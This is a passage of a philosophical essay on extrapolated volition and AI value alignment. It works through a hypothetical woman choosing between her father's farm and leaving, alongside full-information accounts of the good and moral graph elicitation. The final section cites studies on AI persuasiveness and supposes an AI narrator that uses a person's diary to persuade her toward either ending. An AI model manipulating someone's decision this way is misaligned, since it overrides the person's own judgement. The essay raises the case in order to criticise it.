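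A 52 to 45 split does not establish that Ana's extrapolated volition is to stay. If those were the true odds, a second batch of 100 runs would still put leaving ahead a little more than one time in five. A million runs would remove this uncertainty, but they would only establish precisely that she has a 52 per cent chance of ending up wanting to stay. That is a measure of spread, like the 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana. A majority of possible Anas has no more right to commit the actual Ana to a choice than a majority of her neighbours has.

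The last column is more useful. In 94 runs, Ana wishes she had told her father how torn she was before she signed anything. When she stays, she regrets that he took her for a contented farmer and never understood her bad springs. When she leaves, she regrets that he found out from a contract on the kitchen table. She can act on this now, without knowing whether she will stay or leave. If a system told her, she would probably agree at once, so the extrapolation is short. The advice only rules something out, which is signing before she has talked to him. She can accept it under either ideal, because a loyal daughter owes her father the truth and an independent woman speaks for herself.

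Carlsmith expects something like this in his own case. His possible idealized selves may disagree about a lot, but hardly any would devote their lives to eating bricks, so that would be a mistake for him whichever of them he resembled most. Such agreement still needs checking. The simulated Anas might all share a regret that nobody can act on, such as that Ana's father lifted the thing that hurt his back. They might also agree only because the designers made them all unusually frank.

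### How the idealizing affects the count

The last worry applies to the 52 and the 45 as well, because a designer has to decide what to change about Ana before asking her anything. Philosophers have discussed this as full-information accounts of a person's good. In a review, Norlin (1995) explains the idea through an "Ideal Advisor". What is good for Ana is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, in imagination as well as in theory, her situation and the ways her life could go.

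Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind such accounts as a bird's-eye view that would take in the points of view a person would have in all her different possible lives. She doubts that it can determine what is good for a person, as its defenders want. For Ana, it would have to include both the 60-year-old farmer to whom city people seem rootless and the 60-year-old surveyor to whom the valley seems small. Someone who knew only *that* each woman felt this way would miss what it is like to feel it, while someone who felt both at once would be a third person, with an outlook neither woman shares.

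Rosati's second complaint bears directly on self-ideals. As Beaulieu (1997) reports it in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, full-information accounts can't deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be, because they identify someone with the motives she has now, and her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that an ideal is itself part of a person's motivation. That seems a good reply for someone like Fred, whose hope to stop hating is one of his motives. But it doesn't resolve Ana's conflict, because it puts both of her ideals into the extrapolation.

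Removing a person's limits can also distort the question. Murphy (1999) reports an argument by the philosopher David Sobel that the limits an ideal advisor lacks do much to shape how people value things. An Ana who never tired and lived for a thousand years could farm for one century and survey for the next, so she would be a poor guide to a choice that is hard because Ana is 40 and her father can't lift.

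The order in which she learns things might also matter. Carlsmith says that much of what people come to value depends on accidents, such as meeting someone who loves the Stoics and moving to another state with her, and he thinks this could still be true in idealized reflection. Suppose the designers gave every simulated Ana an extra year on a survey site before she began to think, and 61 of the 100 then favoured leaving, but a year on another farm would have led 64 to favour staying. Neither year gives her false information, so the designers can't use accuracy to choose between them. If more than 90 runs still shared the regret about her father under both procedures, that would be a much better reason to trust it than the first 94 runs.

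The post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* suggests why regrets might survive when grand choices don't. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, although each one's paradise would be hell for the others. The post argues that the clause about being "more the people we wished we were" therefore gives most weight to the ideals on which people differ most. A commenter replies that an extrapolation should mostly ignore such visions, except where they would apply to concrete, lived-in situations, but is unsure how to balance what people say they want against their urges.

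Ana's two ideals also lead to much the same everyday conduct. Both a loyal daughter and an independent woman would pay their debts and call home. A system that extrapolated from Ana's everyday conduct would find more agreement than one that began with her ideals, but it would also learn less about the one decision she wants help with.

Carlsmith concludes that nobody can live by forever approximating the self they would become. He treats possible selves as advisors, and each person has to decide which of them to listen to. One could object that this leaves Ana with the arbitrary choice she wanted to avoid. But after hearing from 100 possible selves, and talking to her father because 94 of them told her to, she is choosing with better advice than she had before.

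### Asking other people whether a change was a gain

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces moral graph elicitation, a procedure that uses stories of changing values and has been tried with real people. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should answer a difficult question, and draws out the participant's values, meaning what they think is worth paying attention to in that situation. Participants then read stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and say whether the person became wiser. Their answers become arrows in a graph, pointing from the less wise value to the wiser one, and the AI can follow the values the arrows lead to.

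Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including one about advice on abortion. Some 89 per cent felt the process represented them well, and about as many thought the final graph was fair, even if their value was not voted the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, though nobody had told the system to treat the women as experts.

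This shows that people can judge stories of this kind and accept being outvoted, but not that their judgements are right. The procedure could select a value for Ana, and it can include people who don't see their own lives as stories, because they can still say whether a character has learned something. Its weakness is that a majority's verdict doesn't by itself give Ana a reason to adopt the value. If 400 strangers read about a daughter who moves from duty to honesty about what she can give, and 300 call her wiser, Ana learns what those strangers think, but she gains a reason only if one of them noticed an error that she can recognise. A fair version would also show some readers the same daughter moving the other way, because a good story can make either move look like growth.

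Edelman and colleagues took the idea further in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes "thick models of value" for AI systems and institutions, partly to help a system tell enduring values from fleeting preferences. That would keep a system from mistaking what Ana wanted on one tired evening for what she values, but it would not help the system choose between her two ideals, since she has held both for more than twenty years.

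### A narrator who can make any ending persuasive

In each of these uses, someone has to put the story into words, and increasingly that could be an AI. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports that training and prompting methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

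Persuading someone to leave her parents is harder than persuading her to give to charity or rethink a policy. But Ana's ideals are closely balanced, and people in the choice-blindness experiments adopted views merely because they believed they had already expressed them. A system that knew her diary could tell the story of her homecoming so well that she signed the deed in tears, and it could have moved her to sign the contract in the same way. Her assent would then be worth very little, even though she gave it sincerely and could explain it afterwards.

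Carlsmith considers a test for telling this kind of persuasion from insight. If a process could have convinced you of anything, that counts against it. He notes that the test is too strict as it stands, because people who love their home towns would have loved another town if they had grown up there. Ana would likewise have become attached to a different farm. Her attachment is still her own, but it grew over decades in which she could see the place for herself, whereas the narrator might create one in an hour.

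So the system that extrapolates Ana's values should not also tell her how her story ends. It could give her the dated facts, list what nearly all her possible selves would regret, and leave the story to her. If she wants to hear a story from a machine, she should ask for both endings, told with equal skill on different days, and write down how much she wants to go before the first and after each. If she accepts the homecoming on Monday and the emancipation on Thursday, the system has only measured the spread among her possible selves again, and she still has no answer for her father.
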